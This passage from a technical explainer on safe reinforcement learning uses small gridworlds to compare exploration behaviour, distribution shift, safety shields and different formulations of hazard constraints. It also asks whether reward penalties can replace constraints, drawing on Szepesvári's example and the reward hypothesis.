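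If the experimenter switches off exploration after training, the ranking reverses. Q-learning earns −13 and Sarsa −17, and neither falls. Q-learning's falls come entirely from exploration, since its learned policy follows the edge without stepping off. Sarsa's caution also depends on exploration, so it learns the edge route too if the experimenter gradually reduces the random moves during training.

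Q-learning's estimates leave out only the agent's own random moves. If slippery ground sent the agent the wrong way 10 percent of the time, the slips would be part of the transitions, so the estimates would include them and the agent would keep away from the edge as well.

### What keeps an agent safe while it learns

Reducing exploration late in training prevents late hazard entries but not early ones, which are usually the majority. Preventing early entries requires knowledge that the agent did not get by entering hazards. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains that no policy can be certified as safe without assumptions about how the world behaves. Most algorithms for constrained MDPs therefore guarantee safety only after learning is finished.

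Their own method starts with a rough model of the world, a limit on the model's error, and at least one policy that stays within budget even if the error reaches that limit. It then draws many versions of the world that fit the data so far, and accepts a new policy only if it stays within budget in all of them. As data accumulate, the versions differ less and the agent can try bolder routes. Under these assumptions, the method keeps expected cost within budget in every training episode with high probability. The researchers also tried it on real robots.

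Stricter results are possible on small grids. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) compares two methods that extend a set of safe cells step by step as the agent gathers measurements. The paper reports no safety violations for either method on a synthetic grid where every move goes as intended, a much easier setting than one where the agent can slip.

Results like these need careful reading, because an agent can learn a safe final policy after a dangerous training period. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) evaluates the two separately. On a grid with random deviations, the final policy of its new method had a violation probability of exactly zero, while two rival methods had high probabilities. Separate curves show violations during training, and only those curves are relevant to exploration.

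Designers can also train the agent in a simulator, where falling into the water while exploring does no damage. But the agent then has to work in a world that may differ from the simulator.

### Entering because the map has changed

DeepMind's lava world is a simple example of that problem. The agent has to cross a lake of lava by a bridge. After training, the experimenters randomly move the bridge one cell up or down and test the agent on the new map. The reward matches what the designers want on both maps, so it isn't the cause of any failure on the new one.

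In 2017, after a million training steps, Rainbow averaged a return of −72.5 on the test maps and A2C −78.5. Leike and colleagues describe the agents' behavior as erratic. Some ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out. In the version that Çağatan and Zhao used, moving into the lava subtracts 51 points, so an agent that soon runs into it scores a little below −50. An agent that spends all 100 steps against a wall scores −100. If the 2017 scoring was the same, the averages fit a mixture of these two failures, and few agents could have reached the goal.

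More training on the original map would not have helped, since the agents had already learned it. A constraint on hazard entries would not have helped either, because a policy that stays on the bridge enters no hazards on the training map and so satisfies the constraint there, even if the bridge later moves. The constrained agent on the altered 3-by-5 grid fails in the same way, although it met its budget of 0 on the map where it trained.

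Leike and colleagues propose two remedies. An agent could look for the lava while moving and steer around it, or it could plan a route that stays as far from the lava as possible on the training map, so that a small shift in the lava's position does no harm. The second remedy needs space between the route and the hazards, which the 3-by-5 grid doesn't have because both detours run right beside them.

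The obvious alternative is to train the agent on many maps. The lava world excludes this by design, because the agent would then have already practiced with shifted bridges. This restriction makes sense for a test of generalization, but a designer who wants a safe robot has no reason to follow it.

Agents can still fail after varied training. *Policy Regularization on Globally Accessible States in Cross-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varies the position of the lowest lava row among four rows and includes the lava's position in the agent's input. The goal is worth as much as 50 steps, so the agent has good reason to stay alive. PPO still did poorly when the lava reached the last of the four rows, and the paper's own training method did much better. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis, makes the test harder by scattering deadly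 lava at random. The agent sees the whole grid from above, so the difficulty lies in planning a route rather than seeing the lava.

Language models can fail on the lava world even when the map doesn't change. Çağatan and Zhao tested four models that had not trained on it. The best possible score is about 40, but GPT-4.1-mini averaged −34.9, GPT-5-mini −34.1 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct −54.7. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did best, at −6.5. In one episode GPT-5-mini walked around the lava and scored 40. In another it miscounted the columns, turned upward one stretch too early and scored −55. It had identified the lava correctly and was trying to avoid it, so neither a better reward nor a constraint would have addressed the mistake. If those two scores are typical, GPT-5-mini succeeded in about one in five episodes. The same four models scored between 43 and 46 on the island grid, close to the maximum.

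If the designer has an accurate map at the time of use, a shield can prevent entries without retraining. A shield is a program that checks each move the agent chooses and replaces any unsafe one. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) tested shields on grids that had changed since training. A simple shield intervenes only at the last moment, which can leave the agent moving back and forth at the edge of a hazard without ever reaching the goal. The paper's shield looks several moves ahead. When it predicts a hazard, it simulates how the agent would perform with the shield in place and revises the agent's estimates for nearby cells, so that the agent picks a good detour rather than just a safe next move. Looking only a few moves ahead was often enough to find the best path.

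The shield's guarantee is strict, but it depends on a correct model of which moves are safe, a fallback controller that can always keep the agent safe, and a safe starting position. A designer who can supply all three has already solved much of the problem without the shield. If the map is outdated, the shield would fail just as the agent does. A correct map would let the shield stop an agent whose reward favors crossing, and could let it prevent hazard entries during exploration.

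An agent can instead keep learning after the change, but it then has to explore again. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) uses grids where the lava stays in place but its effect changes. In one, lava that was safe to cross starts to end the episode, and an agent used to crossing it can discover this only by walking into it. In another, deadly lava becomes harmless, but an agent that has learned to avoid it has no reason to find out, so it stays safe and keeps taking unnecessarily long routes.

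A moved bridge is only one kind of change. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five, which affect where the agent starts, what it observes, how its chosen actions are carried out, how the world responds, or how the reward works. In the paper's gridworld experiments with DQN, A2C and PPO, no method did best under every change tested, so success with a moved bridge is weak evidence that an agent will cope with a faulty sensor or a slipping wheel. Q-learning's route along the cliff is safe as long as every move goes where the agent intends. If a worn wheel later sent a tenth of its moves in random directions, the agent would fall about as often as it did while exploring, even though the map had not changed.

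## What it means to respect a constraint

Suppose the designer of the robot with the worn wheel had told it to stay off the cliff. It now falls in roughly a quarter of its attempts, and whether that breaks the rule depends on what the rule limits. Let N be the number of hazard entries in an episode and P the probability under the agent's policy. "Avoid the hazard" then has four main readings:

- Expected entries, E[N] ≤ d. The average number of entries stays within the budget. This is the constraint used so far.
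- Chance of any entry, P(N ≥ 1) ≤ δ. At most a fraction δ of episodes contain an entry.
- No entry, almost surely, P(N = 0) = 1. "Almost surely" is the mathematical term for "with probability one".
- A limit at every step, P(entry at step t) ≤ ξₜ for each t.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven formulations, which are variants of these four.

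### Same average, different risk

On the 3-by-5 grid without slips, four policies are enough to distinguish the readings. One of them moves right, into the first hazard cell, then up and along the top row. It takes 6 moves and enters exactly one hazard cell in every episode.

| Policy | Expected entries | Chance of any entry | Most entries in one episode | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour every time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 44 |
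| Straight in one episode out of three, otherwise detour | 1 | 1/3 | 3 | 44⅔ |
| One hazard cell every time | 1 | 1 | 1 | 44 |
| Straight every time | 3 | 1 | 3 | 46 |

The two middle policies have the same expected number of hazard entries, so both meet a budget of 1 exactly, but neither is safer in general. If the designer limits the chance of any entry to one half, only the mixed policy passes, because it enters no hazards in two episodes out of three. If the designer instead allows at most one entry in any episode, only the policy that always enters one cell passes.

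*SteinGate* (2026) criticizes the expected count because a policy can offset rare catastrophes with many safe runs. It instead limits the average of a function of each episode's total cost, and the designer can choose that function to give bad episodes more weight. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) includes a constraint of this kind, which limits the average amount by which an episode exceeds its allowance. With an allowance of one entry, the mixed policy exceeds it by two in a third of its episodes, for an average of 2/3, and the one-cell policy never exceeds it.

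### One bit of memory

An ordinary cost adds up over an episode, but whether the agent has ever entered a hazard is a yes-or-no question. Chow and colleagues show how to express it as an ordinary cost by adding one bit of memory to the state. The bit m starts at 1, meaning that the agent has not yet entered a hazard. In each cell x, the new cost and the next value of the bit are

$$\hat{c} = m \cdot \mathbf{1}[x \text{ is a hazard}], \qquad m' = m \cdot \mathbf{1}[x \text{ is not a hazard}]$$

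where **1**[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The first hazard cell costs 1 and sets the bit to 0, and after that every hazard cell costs 0. On the straight route the three costs are 1, 0 and 0 instead of 1, 1 and 1. As with hazards that end the episode, the total can then only be 0 or 1, so its average is the probability of ever entering:

$$E\Big[\sum_t \hat{c}_t\Big] = P(N \ge 1)$$

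A budget of δ on the new cost is exactly the chance limit, so any method for constrained MDPs can work with it. This translation doubles the number of states, from 15 to 30 on the worked grid. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) also finds an exact translation, using a modified version of the process in which the long-run share of time spent in obstacles equals the probability of ever hitting one.

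The bit also changes what the agent does after its first entry. Suppose the agent slips into the first hazard cell. The goal is 3 moves away through the other two hazard cells, or 5 moves away around them. With the bit at 0, further entries carry no penalty, so the best policy is to go straight through them. This makes sense if the first entry already makes the robot worthless, but not if each entry adds damage.

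The new cost never exceeds the plain count, so P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N]. A budget of 0.1 expected entries therefore guarantees that at most 10 percent of episodes contain an entry, but it is stricter than necessary. Without slips, this budget lets the agent go straight in one episode out of 30, for a return of about 44.07. A 10 percent limit on the chance of any entry lets the agent go straight in one episode out of 10, for a return of 44.2. The inequality gives no useful bound on that chance when the budget is 1 or more.

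In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this inequality for discounted costs and stress that the two constraints are not equivalent. Discounting weakens the guarantee because late violations count for less. By their formula, with a discount factor of 0.99 and episodes of about 100 steps, a nominal limit of 5 percent guarantees only a limit of about 8.6 percent.

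### Limits at every step

A limit on the chance of entering a hazard at each step can allow a much higher chance over a whole episode. Suppose an agent enters the first hazard cell on its first move in half of its episodes. In the other half, it takes the top row, steps down into the last hazard cell on its fifth move and then reaches the goal. The chance of an entry is at most 50 percent at each step, but every episode contains one. Even a small limit can allow a high chance over many steps. If the chance of an entry is 1 percent at each of 100 steps, independently, about 63 percent of episodes contain at least one.

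A limit can also be required to hold with certainty at every step. Because an entry costs either 0 or 1, any such limit below 1 is the same as a ban. These limits are more useful for costs that vary in size. Wachi and colleagues give the example of a speed limit that changes during a drive.

A limit at each step can also enforce a cap on the whole episode. If the agent may enter one hazard cell per episode, it starts with an allowance of 1, and no step may use more than what is left. After one entry the allowance is 0 and every hazard cell is off limits. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar idea to check actions as the agent runs, with a threshold that depends on the remaining budget and time. Under an episode cap, the agent has to remember how much of its allowance it has used. Jiang and colleagues point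 out that a policy without such memory can be suboptimal or even violate the cap, whereas a budget on the average needs no memory.

McMahan (2025) describes another kind of limit in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. An "anytime" constraint requires the running total to stay within the limit after every step. For hazard entries, this is equivalent to limiting the final total, because the count never goes down. The constraint matters when the total can fall as well as rise, as with the charge used from a battery that the agent can recharge.

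### Why slips rule out a budget of zero

When the limit is zero, capping the expected number of hazard entries, capping the probability of any entry, and banning entry outright all require the agent to have zero probability of entering a hazard. If the agent never slips, the detour satisfies all three constraints.

Now suppose each move slips with probability 0.05, the rate in Chow and colleagues' experiments. The starting cell has the outer wall on its left and three neighbors, one of which is the first hazard cell. An agent that chooses to go up lands in that hazard with probability 0.05 × 1/3, or about 1.7 percent. The risk is the same if it chooses to go down or into the wall, and much higher if it chooses to go right. Since every first move risks landing in the hazard, no policy meets a budget of 0, and the problem is infeasible.

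The rest of the detour adds risk, because each of the three cells above the hazards also has three neighbors, including one hazard. Counting the extra moves that slips cause, the chance of entering a hazard at least once on the way to the goal is about 6.7 percent. The expected number of entries is about 0.07 if the agent takes the safest way out of any hazard cell it enters. No policy on this grid can lower either number. A 5 percent limit on the chance of entry is therefore infeasible too, but a 10 percent limit is feasible.

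More space between the agent and the hazards would reduce the risk but not eliminate it. If the start and the whole route were two cells from the nearest hazard, the agent would usually have to slip twice in a row to enter one, which has roughly one chance in several thousand of happening at each point. To eliminate the risk, the designer would have to add a wall or stop the slipping.

An outright ban gives no way to choose among policies that all carry some risk. The method of Castellano and colleagues rules out every move after which the agent can't be certain of staying safe. On the slippery grid, that means every move from every cell before the goal. The method therefore has no basis for preferring the detour, which enters a hazard in about 7 percent of episodes, to the straight route, which enters one in nearly all of them.

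Designers need a second-best aim for such cases. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, aim to train agents that incur zero cost. They prove that, in a finite MDP, an idealized form of their update converges to the lowest achievable cost, which is zero if a zero-cost policy exists, and to the highest return among policies with that cost. On the slippery grid, with a discount factor near 1, an agent trained with this idealized update would take the detour. *FAITH* (2026) proposes a different aim for deterministic systems: the agent maximizes return subject to safety where it can stay safe, and minimizes the peak harm where a violation is unavoidable. This helps when some violations are worse than others, but all hazard cells on the worked grid are equally bad.

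### Safe now, and able to stay safe

*FAITH*'s rule depends on knowing where the agent can still avoid a violation. A car heading for a wall hasn't hit anything yet, but if it is going too fast for its brakes, every action leads to a crash. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that "some safe states inevitably lead to failure" and calls a state viable if the agent can still avoid failure from there over a set number of steps.

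Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, but tie it to a particular policy. A state is safe if it satisfies the constraints now. It is feasible under a policy if an agent following that policy from there stays safe forever with probability one. Without slips, the second cell of the top row is feasible under the detour policy, but not under a policy that steps down from it into the hazard. The cell is viable in either case, because viability requires only that some policy can keep the agent safe.

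Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a procedure that finds the viable states by elimination. Start with K₀, the set of all states that are safe now. Then repeat the step

$$K_{k+1} = \{\, s \in K_k : \text{some action leads from } s \text{ into } K_k \text{ with probability } 1 \,\}$$

After k rounds, the remaining states are those from which the agent can be certain of staying safe for k more moves. Without slips, all 12 non-hazard cells of the worked grid remain, since each has at least one move that avoids the hazards.

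With slips, the set shrinks to the goal in two rounds. The first removes the starting cell and the six cells directly above and below the hazards, leaving the four corners and the goal. The second removes the corners, because a slip can carry the agent from any corner to a cell already removed. That leaves only the goal, where the episode ends. An agent in a corner is therefore certain to be safe for one more move, but an agent at the start is not.

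Wang and Zhang estimate these sets from recorded data, without a map. Wrongly removing a state is worse than wrongly keeping one, which a later round can still correct. A removed state never comes back, and its absence can cause the removal of states that lead to it. Wang and Zhang's guarantee for the learned sets assumes that moves are deterministic, so it would not cover the slippery grid.

### Matching the reading to the hazard

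A limit on the expected count works well when the harm is tolerable wear. If each crossing wears down a robot's tires by the same amount, three crossings in one episode do as much damage as one crossing in each of three episodes, so the average measures what the owner cares about. Chow and colleagues give system maintenance as an application. A cap on every episode is better for something that can run out partway through, such as the charge in an electric car that has to reach the next charging station.

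A ban suits hazards where one entry is a disaster, such as a collision with a person. Wagner and colleagues argue that in such settings there is "no meaningful notion of an 'acceptable' amount of catastrophic failure". They are right that a designer shouldn't pick a positive budget just because it makes training easier. But where slips make zero risk impossible, the risk remains even if the designer refuses to name an acceptable chance. The designer can change the robot or its surroundings, decide not to use the robot, or set a small limit on the chance of any entry. For a disaster, that limit is better than one on the expected number of entries, because it controls how likely the disaster is to happen at all.

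Most gridworld papers still use the expected count, as does constrained reinforcement learning more widely. Wachi and colleagues call it one of the most popular formulations, and *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that most methods for constrained MDPs rely on cumulative cost. This is largely because expected costs add up in the same way as expected rewards, so existing algorithms need few changes. McMahan notes that for the other types of constraint, even finding a feasible policy can be computationally intractable in general. The difficulty arises because the running totals of arbitrary costs can take a huge number of values. But one bit is enough to record whether an agent has ever entered a hazard, so difficulty is a weak reason to use the expected count on a grid where a single entry is a disaster.

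A paper's wording can obscure whether its constraint applies to every episode or only to the average. Chow and colleagues formally constrain the average on their 25-by-25 grid, but they describe the agent's goal as passing through obstacles at most d₀ times, which sounds like a cap on every episode. Under the formal constraint, an agent with a budget of 5 could cross ten obstacles in half of its episodes and none in the rest.

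"With high probability" is easy to misread in a similar way. In the safety theorem of Vignola and colleagues, the phrase refers to chance in the learning process. It means that training will probably produce only policies whose expected cost is within budget, not that most episodes will be free of violations. They also point out that testing can only estimate a policy's expected cost from a limited number of episodes. A test without violations is even weaker evidence that a policy never enters a hazard, since a policy that enters one in 1 percent of episodes has about a 37 percent chance of completing 100 test episodes without doing so.

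## Whether a penalty in the reward can replace a constraint

Constrained agents need a second signal and a special training method, so a designer who has decided what "avoid the hazard" means may still prefer to train an ordinary agent and subtract a penalty of p points from the reward for each hazard entry. On the 3-by-5 grid without slips, the straight route then returns 46 − 3p and the detour still returns 44, so any penalty above 2/3 of a point per entry makes the agent take the detour.

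A large enough penalty in the reward can replace an outright ban on entering hazards, but usually not a budget that allows some entries.

### Why a large enough penalty works as a ban

Take any world with finitely many states and actions in which episodes have a maximum length, and count the time left as part of the state. Only finitely many policies choose one fixed action per state. Let C_min be the lowest expected number of hazard entries among them, and let δ be the gap between C_min and the next-lowest number. Let R_max and R_min be the highest and lowest expected returns before any penalty. Suppose the designer chooses

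$$p > \frac{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}{\delta}$$

A policy π that enters hazards more often than necessary has at least C_min + δ expected entries. Compare it with a safest policy π₀, which has C_min:

$$R(\pi) - pC(\pi) \;\le\; R_{\max} - p(C_{\min} + \delta) \;<\; R_{\min} - pC_{\min} \;\le\; R(\pi_0) - pC(\pi_0)$$

The middle inequality is a rearrangement of the condition on p. Every policy with unnecessary entries therefore scores lower than every safest policy. The safest policies all have the same expected penalty, so the agent chooses the one with the highest return. Allowing random policies doesn't change the result, because their returns and entries are averages over policies with fixed actions.

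If some policy never enters a hazard, C_min is 0, and the penalized agent has the same best policy as a constrained agent with a budget of 0. On slippery ground, where a budget of 0 may rule out every policy, the penalized agent still chooses the policy with the fewest expected entries. The penalty has to be finite, because an infinite penalty, like a ban, leaves the agent unable to choose among policies that all carry some risk.

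*Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves a similar result for discounted returns. Above some finite penalty, every optimal policy is safe and also solves the constrained problem. The threshold depends on the rewards, the discount factor and the longest possible delay between the point where failure becomes unavoidable and the failure itself. Longer delays require larger penalties because discounting shrinks late penalties. With a discount factor of 0.9, a crash ten steps after the last chance to brake counts for only about 35 percent of its nominal penalty, so the penalty has to be nearly three times as large to have the same effect.

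### How large is large enough?

The threshold depends on the map. If avoiding h hazard entries takes k extra moves, the penalty has to exceed k/h.

| Map | What avoiding the hazard costs | Entries avoided | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked grid | 2 extra moves | 3 | above 2/3 |
| One hazard cell, long way round | 10 extra moves | 1 | above 10 |
| Hazards fill the whole third column | the goal | 1 | above 146 |

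A penalty of 1 works on the first map but not on the second. On the third map, the agent can't reach the goal without crossing a hazard. If episodes end after 100 moves, as in the DeepMind grids, an agent that never crosses gets a return of −100 and one that crosses gets 46 − p, so the penalty must exceed 146 to prevent crossing. The proof above gives the same threshold for any arrangement of hazards on this grid without slips, since returns before penalties range from −100 to 46 and the number of hazard entries is a whole number. A designer who knows only the size of the grid would therefore choose a penalty more than 200 times as large as the worked map requires.

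Slips raise the threshold even when the map stays the same. Suppose the agent slips into the middle hazard cell. The goal is two moves away through the last hazard cell, or four moves away around it. The two extra moves avoid only one hazard entry, so the penalty has to exceed about 2 before the agent goes around. With a penalty of 1, the agent takes the detour from the start but continues through the hazard after a slip.

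Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, try to calculate a sufficient penalty from general properties of the world. They study hazards that end the episode. Their smallest example has a goal two moves away and an unsafe state one move away, with a reward of −1 per move. Reaching the goal loses 2 points, so the agent prefers the unsafe state unless the reward for entering it is below −2. Their general formula for that reward is

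$$\bar{R}_{\min} = \min\left\{ R_{\min},\; (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C} \right\}$$

In this formula, R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards for a single move. D, the diameter, is the longest expected time to finish among policies that are certain to finish. C, the controllability, measures how much the agent's choices affect whether it ends up safe. It is defined as 1 for deterministic worlds and falls toward 0 as outcomes depend more on chance.

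The formula can give a much larger penalty than needed. If the hazards on the worked grid end the episode, rewards range from −1 to 49, and the longest way to finish takes 11 moves, along one outer row and back along the other, so the formula gives −550. But with 50 points at the goal, the agent already takes the detour without any penalty. This grid is a counterexample to Nangue Tasse and colleagues' claim that any milder penalty makes the best policy unsafe whatever the task rewards are. Their formula is better read as a guarantee for a designer who doesn't know the task rewards in advance.

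Calculating D and C requires detailed knowledge of the world, so their practical method estimates the penalty during training. Whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, it receives a negative reward equal in size to the gap between the lowest and highest values it has estimated so far. They tested the method on a small lava grid where a quarter of moves were random, and also tried fixed penalties between 0 and 5. Larger penalties made learning slower.

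A large penalty can also stop learning altogether. Mani and colleagues trained DQN agents on the island grid, and the agents kept moving back and forth near the start even though reaching the goal would have earned more reward. They had stopped exploring before they could correct their early estimates. Mani and colleagues also tried resetting the agent during training, a known remedy for agents that rely too heavily on early experience. The resets caused many more failures and did not improve performance much.

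The proof sets only a lower limit on the penalty, and a cautious designer would choose a penalty far above it. But an agent that learns by trial and error may do worse as the penalty grows.

### The budget that no fixed penalty reproduces

Now let the budget be 1. As before, the best policy on the worked grid is to go straight with probability 1/3, for a return of 44⅔. Let q be the probability that a penalized agent goes straight. Its expected return after the penalty is

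$$(1-q)\cdot 44 + q\,(46 - 3p) = 44 + (2 - 3p)\,q$$

This is a straight line in q, so the best value of q lies at one end unless the line is flat.

| Penalty per entry | Straight every time | Straight with probability 1/3 | Detour every time | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 44.2 | 44.07 | 44 | straight every time |
| 2/3 | 44 | 44 | 44 | all tie |
| 0.7 | 43.9 | 43.97 | 44 | detour every time |

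At a penalty of exactly 2/3, the policy the designer wants, which crosses 1/3 of the time, maximizes reward. Crossing every time earns the same reward but uses three times the budget, so the reward doesn't favor the policy the designer wants.

That is acceptable on this grid, because a penalty of 0.7 keeps the agent within budget and loses only 2/3 of a point. The loss can be much greater on other grids. When hazards fill the third column and the budget is 0.5, a constrained agent crosses in half of its episodes and returns −27 on average. With a penalty below 146, the agent crosses in every episode and uses twice the budget. With a penalty above 146, it gives up the goal in every episode and returns −100.

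Each policy is a point on a graph with expected hazard entries on the horizontal axis and expected return on the vertical axis. Policies with fixed actions are scattered points, and random policies fill the area between them to form a polygon. Lowering a line of slope p from above until it touches the polygon finds the best policy for a penalty p. The line touches at a corner, or along a whole edge if the slopes match. A budget is a vertical line, which often cuts an edge between two corners. On a grid with many routes, the corners may lie close together, and some fixed penalty can then come close to the constrained optimum, though the designer still has to find that penalty.

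A penalty can still fail to replace a constraint when random policies are ruled out. Suppose three routes have 0, 1 and 2 hazard entries and return 44, 44.5 and 46. With a budget of one entry, the middle route is best. But with a penalty below 1 per entry, the route with two entries scores highest, and with a penalty above 1, the route with none does. No penalty makes the middle route best because, on a plot of return against hazard entries, it lies below the line joining the other two.

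*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, proves the same kind of failure for a problem with no agent. The problem is to minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, and its solution is arcsin ε. If the constraint is replaced by a penalty, so that the objective is cos x + c sin x, every c below 1 gives π/2, which breaks the limit. Every c above 1 gives 0, which puts sin x below the limit but gives the worst possible value of cos x. At c = 1, the two endpoints tie.

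#### Penalizing the average instead of the entry

A penalty can hit the budget if it applies to the excess of the average over the budget, instead of to each entry. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on training constrained agents, explains that the shape of such a penalty matters. Suppose the designer subtracts ρ times the square of the excess. On the worked grid with a budget of 1, the best policy maximizes

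$$44 + 2q - \rho\,\max(0,\,3q - 1)^2$$

and has 1 + 1/(3ρ) expected entries. With ρ = 1 that is 1.33 entries, and with ρ = 10 it is 1.03. The agent always goes slightly over, because the square makes a small excess almost free. If the designer drops the square and charges ρ times the excess itself, any ρ above 2/3 gives exactly the 1/3 mixture. The charge then has a kink at the budget, which stops the agent there.

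A penalty for crossing that depends on how often the same policy crosses in other episodes does not turn the budget into a reward. A reward depends on what happens in the current step, and the agent can't determine that frequency from the cell it is in. A training program can calculate the average from many episodes and adjust the policy accordingly, but it is then solving the constrained problem.

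#### Szepesvári's two-state example

Csaba Szepesvári's 2020 blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* makes the same point with an even smaller world of two states, left and right. In the left state, the agent can stay, for no reward, or move right. Moving right earns +1 on the main reward and −1 on a second reward. In the right state, the agent can only stay, which earns +1 on both. The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts. The constraint requires the expected second reward to be at least 0.

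Suppose the agent starts on the left in three episodes out of four. Always moving right gives the second reward an average of −0.75 + 0.25 = −0.5, which breaks the constraint. Never moving right satisfies the constraint but gives up main reward that the agent could have earned. The best policy moves right with probability 1/3 (coincidentally the same as in the worked grid), which gives an average second reward of 0 and an average main reward of 0.5. If the designer instead adds the second reward to the main one with weight λ, moving right is worth 1 − λ and staying is worth 0. The agent then always moves right when λ is below 1, never does when λ is above 1, and is indifferent when λ is 1.

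Szepesvári's example also shows that the best action in a state can depend on how often episodes begin elsewhere. If the agent starts on the left in only 60 percent of episodes, it should move right from there with probability 2/3. In an ordinary MDP, one policy is best from every starting state. The same dependence appears in the worked grid if half of its episodes begin in the top row, where a shortest route to the goal avoids the hazards. An average budget of 1 then lets the agent go straight in two thirds of the other episodes.

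Szepesvári calls the attempt to merge the rewards with the right fixed weight "the scalarization fallacy". The constrained solution is one of the best policies at that weight, but another policy can be just as good by that measure without solving the constrained problem. He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each move a third of the time, Alice does equally well with any strategy, including always playing rock. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and beat her. To prevent Bob from gaining an advantage, she must also pick each move a third of the time.

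### The reward hypothesis

Szepesvári aimed his example at the reward hypothesis, proposed by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximizing the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. If the hypothesis is right, a designer can in principle always use a better reward instead of a separate constraint.

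The case against it runs as follows on the worked grid:

- A designer can have the goal of maximizing return with at most one expected hazard entry per episode.
- Every best policy for that goal goes straight with probability 1/3.
- For any fixed reward on the cells and moves, some policy that never randomizes is at least as good as every other policy.
- So no fixed reward singles out the policies that the designer wants.

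The argument covers every fixed reward, including those with bonuses for particular cells or penalties for particular moves. Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis "appears to be limiting" unless the problem has no such constraints. Defenders of the hypothesis can deny that an average budget is a proper goal, or they can give the agent a larger state or a reward that changes.

#### Is a budget a proper goal?

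Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which goals a reward can express. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between gambles over histories, where a history is everything the agent observes and does. They prove that a reward for single steps, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can represent the preferences if and only if five axioms hold. Four come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s:

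- Completeness: the designer can compare any two gambles, even if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: the preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Under the fifth axiom, adding the same first step to two histories may weaken the preference between them by some factor, as discounting does, but can't reverse it.

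Bowling and colleagues show with a four-history example that constrained problems can violate independence and continuity. The worked grid with a budget of 1 does so too. The designer prefers always taking the detour to always going straight, because going straight breaks the budget. This preference reverses, violating independence, when the agent follows each policy in only one episode out of three and takes the detour in the other two. Mixing the detour with itself still returns 44, while going straight in a third of episodes (the 1/3 mixture) keeps within budget and returns 44⅔.

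Continuity fails at the edge of the budget. The designer ranks the 1/3 mixture above the detour and the detour above going straight every time. Continuity would require some blend of the 1/3 mixture and going straight every time to be exactly as good as the detour. But any such blend crosses in more than a third of episodes, which breaks the budget and makes it worse than the detour.

A defender can reply that these violations reveal a flaw in the goal. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives the usual argument for independence. Suppose two gambles share one part and differ in the other, and a coin that has already been tossed decides which part applies, but the result is still hidden. If the coin landed on the shared part, the choice between the gambles makes no difference, so only the other case should guide it. By this reasoning, a designer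 who rejects crossing on its own should also reject crossing in a third of episodes.

The reply is persuasive when the budget is a rough substitute for a price, as with tire wear, where nothing special happens at an average of one entry. A penalty equal to the cost of the wear then describes the owner's interests better than a budget does. The reply is weaker when the limit comes from outside, such as a legal cap on average emissions. The operator of a factory under such a cap does care how often the other runs pollute, and the cap still applies even though this concern violates independence. Bowling and colleagues specify what someone who accepts the hypothesis has to assume about goals, but they neither confirm nor refute it.

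#### Picking the best policy or ranking all of them

Whether a penalty can replace a constraint also depends on what the reward is required to do. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that for any policy that never randomizes, there is a reward that makes it optimal. They consider this too weak a test because training on a complex problem seldom finds the best policy, so the reward should also rank the imperfect policies that training might produce.

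They prove that, by that standard, a reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. It therefore can't express maximizing one objective subject to a threshold on another, except in trivial cases such as a threshold that every policy meets. The worked grid shows why. As the probability of crossing rises from 0 to 1, a weighted sum of return and entries always rises, always falls or stays level, but under a budget of 1, policies rise in the designer's ranking until 1/3 and then drop.

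Even a ban fails this test if it means that the designer ranks policies by hazard entries first and uses return only to break ties. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward can't express such a ranking when the two objectives genuinely differ. For example, one agent wanders safely until its 100 moves run out, and another takes the detour in 999 episodes out of 1,000 and goes straight in the other. The designer ranks the wanderer higher because it never enters a hazard. A penalized reward gives the wanderer −100 and the second agent 44.002 − 0.003p, so it agrees with the designer only if p is above about 48,000. If the second agent crosses only once in a million episodes, the penalty has to be about a thousand times larger, and no finite penalty is enough for every such comparison.

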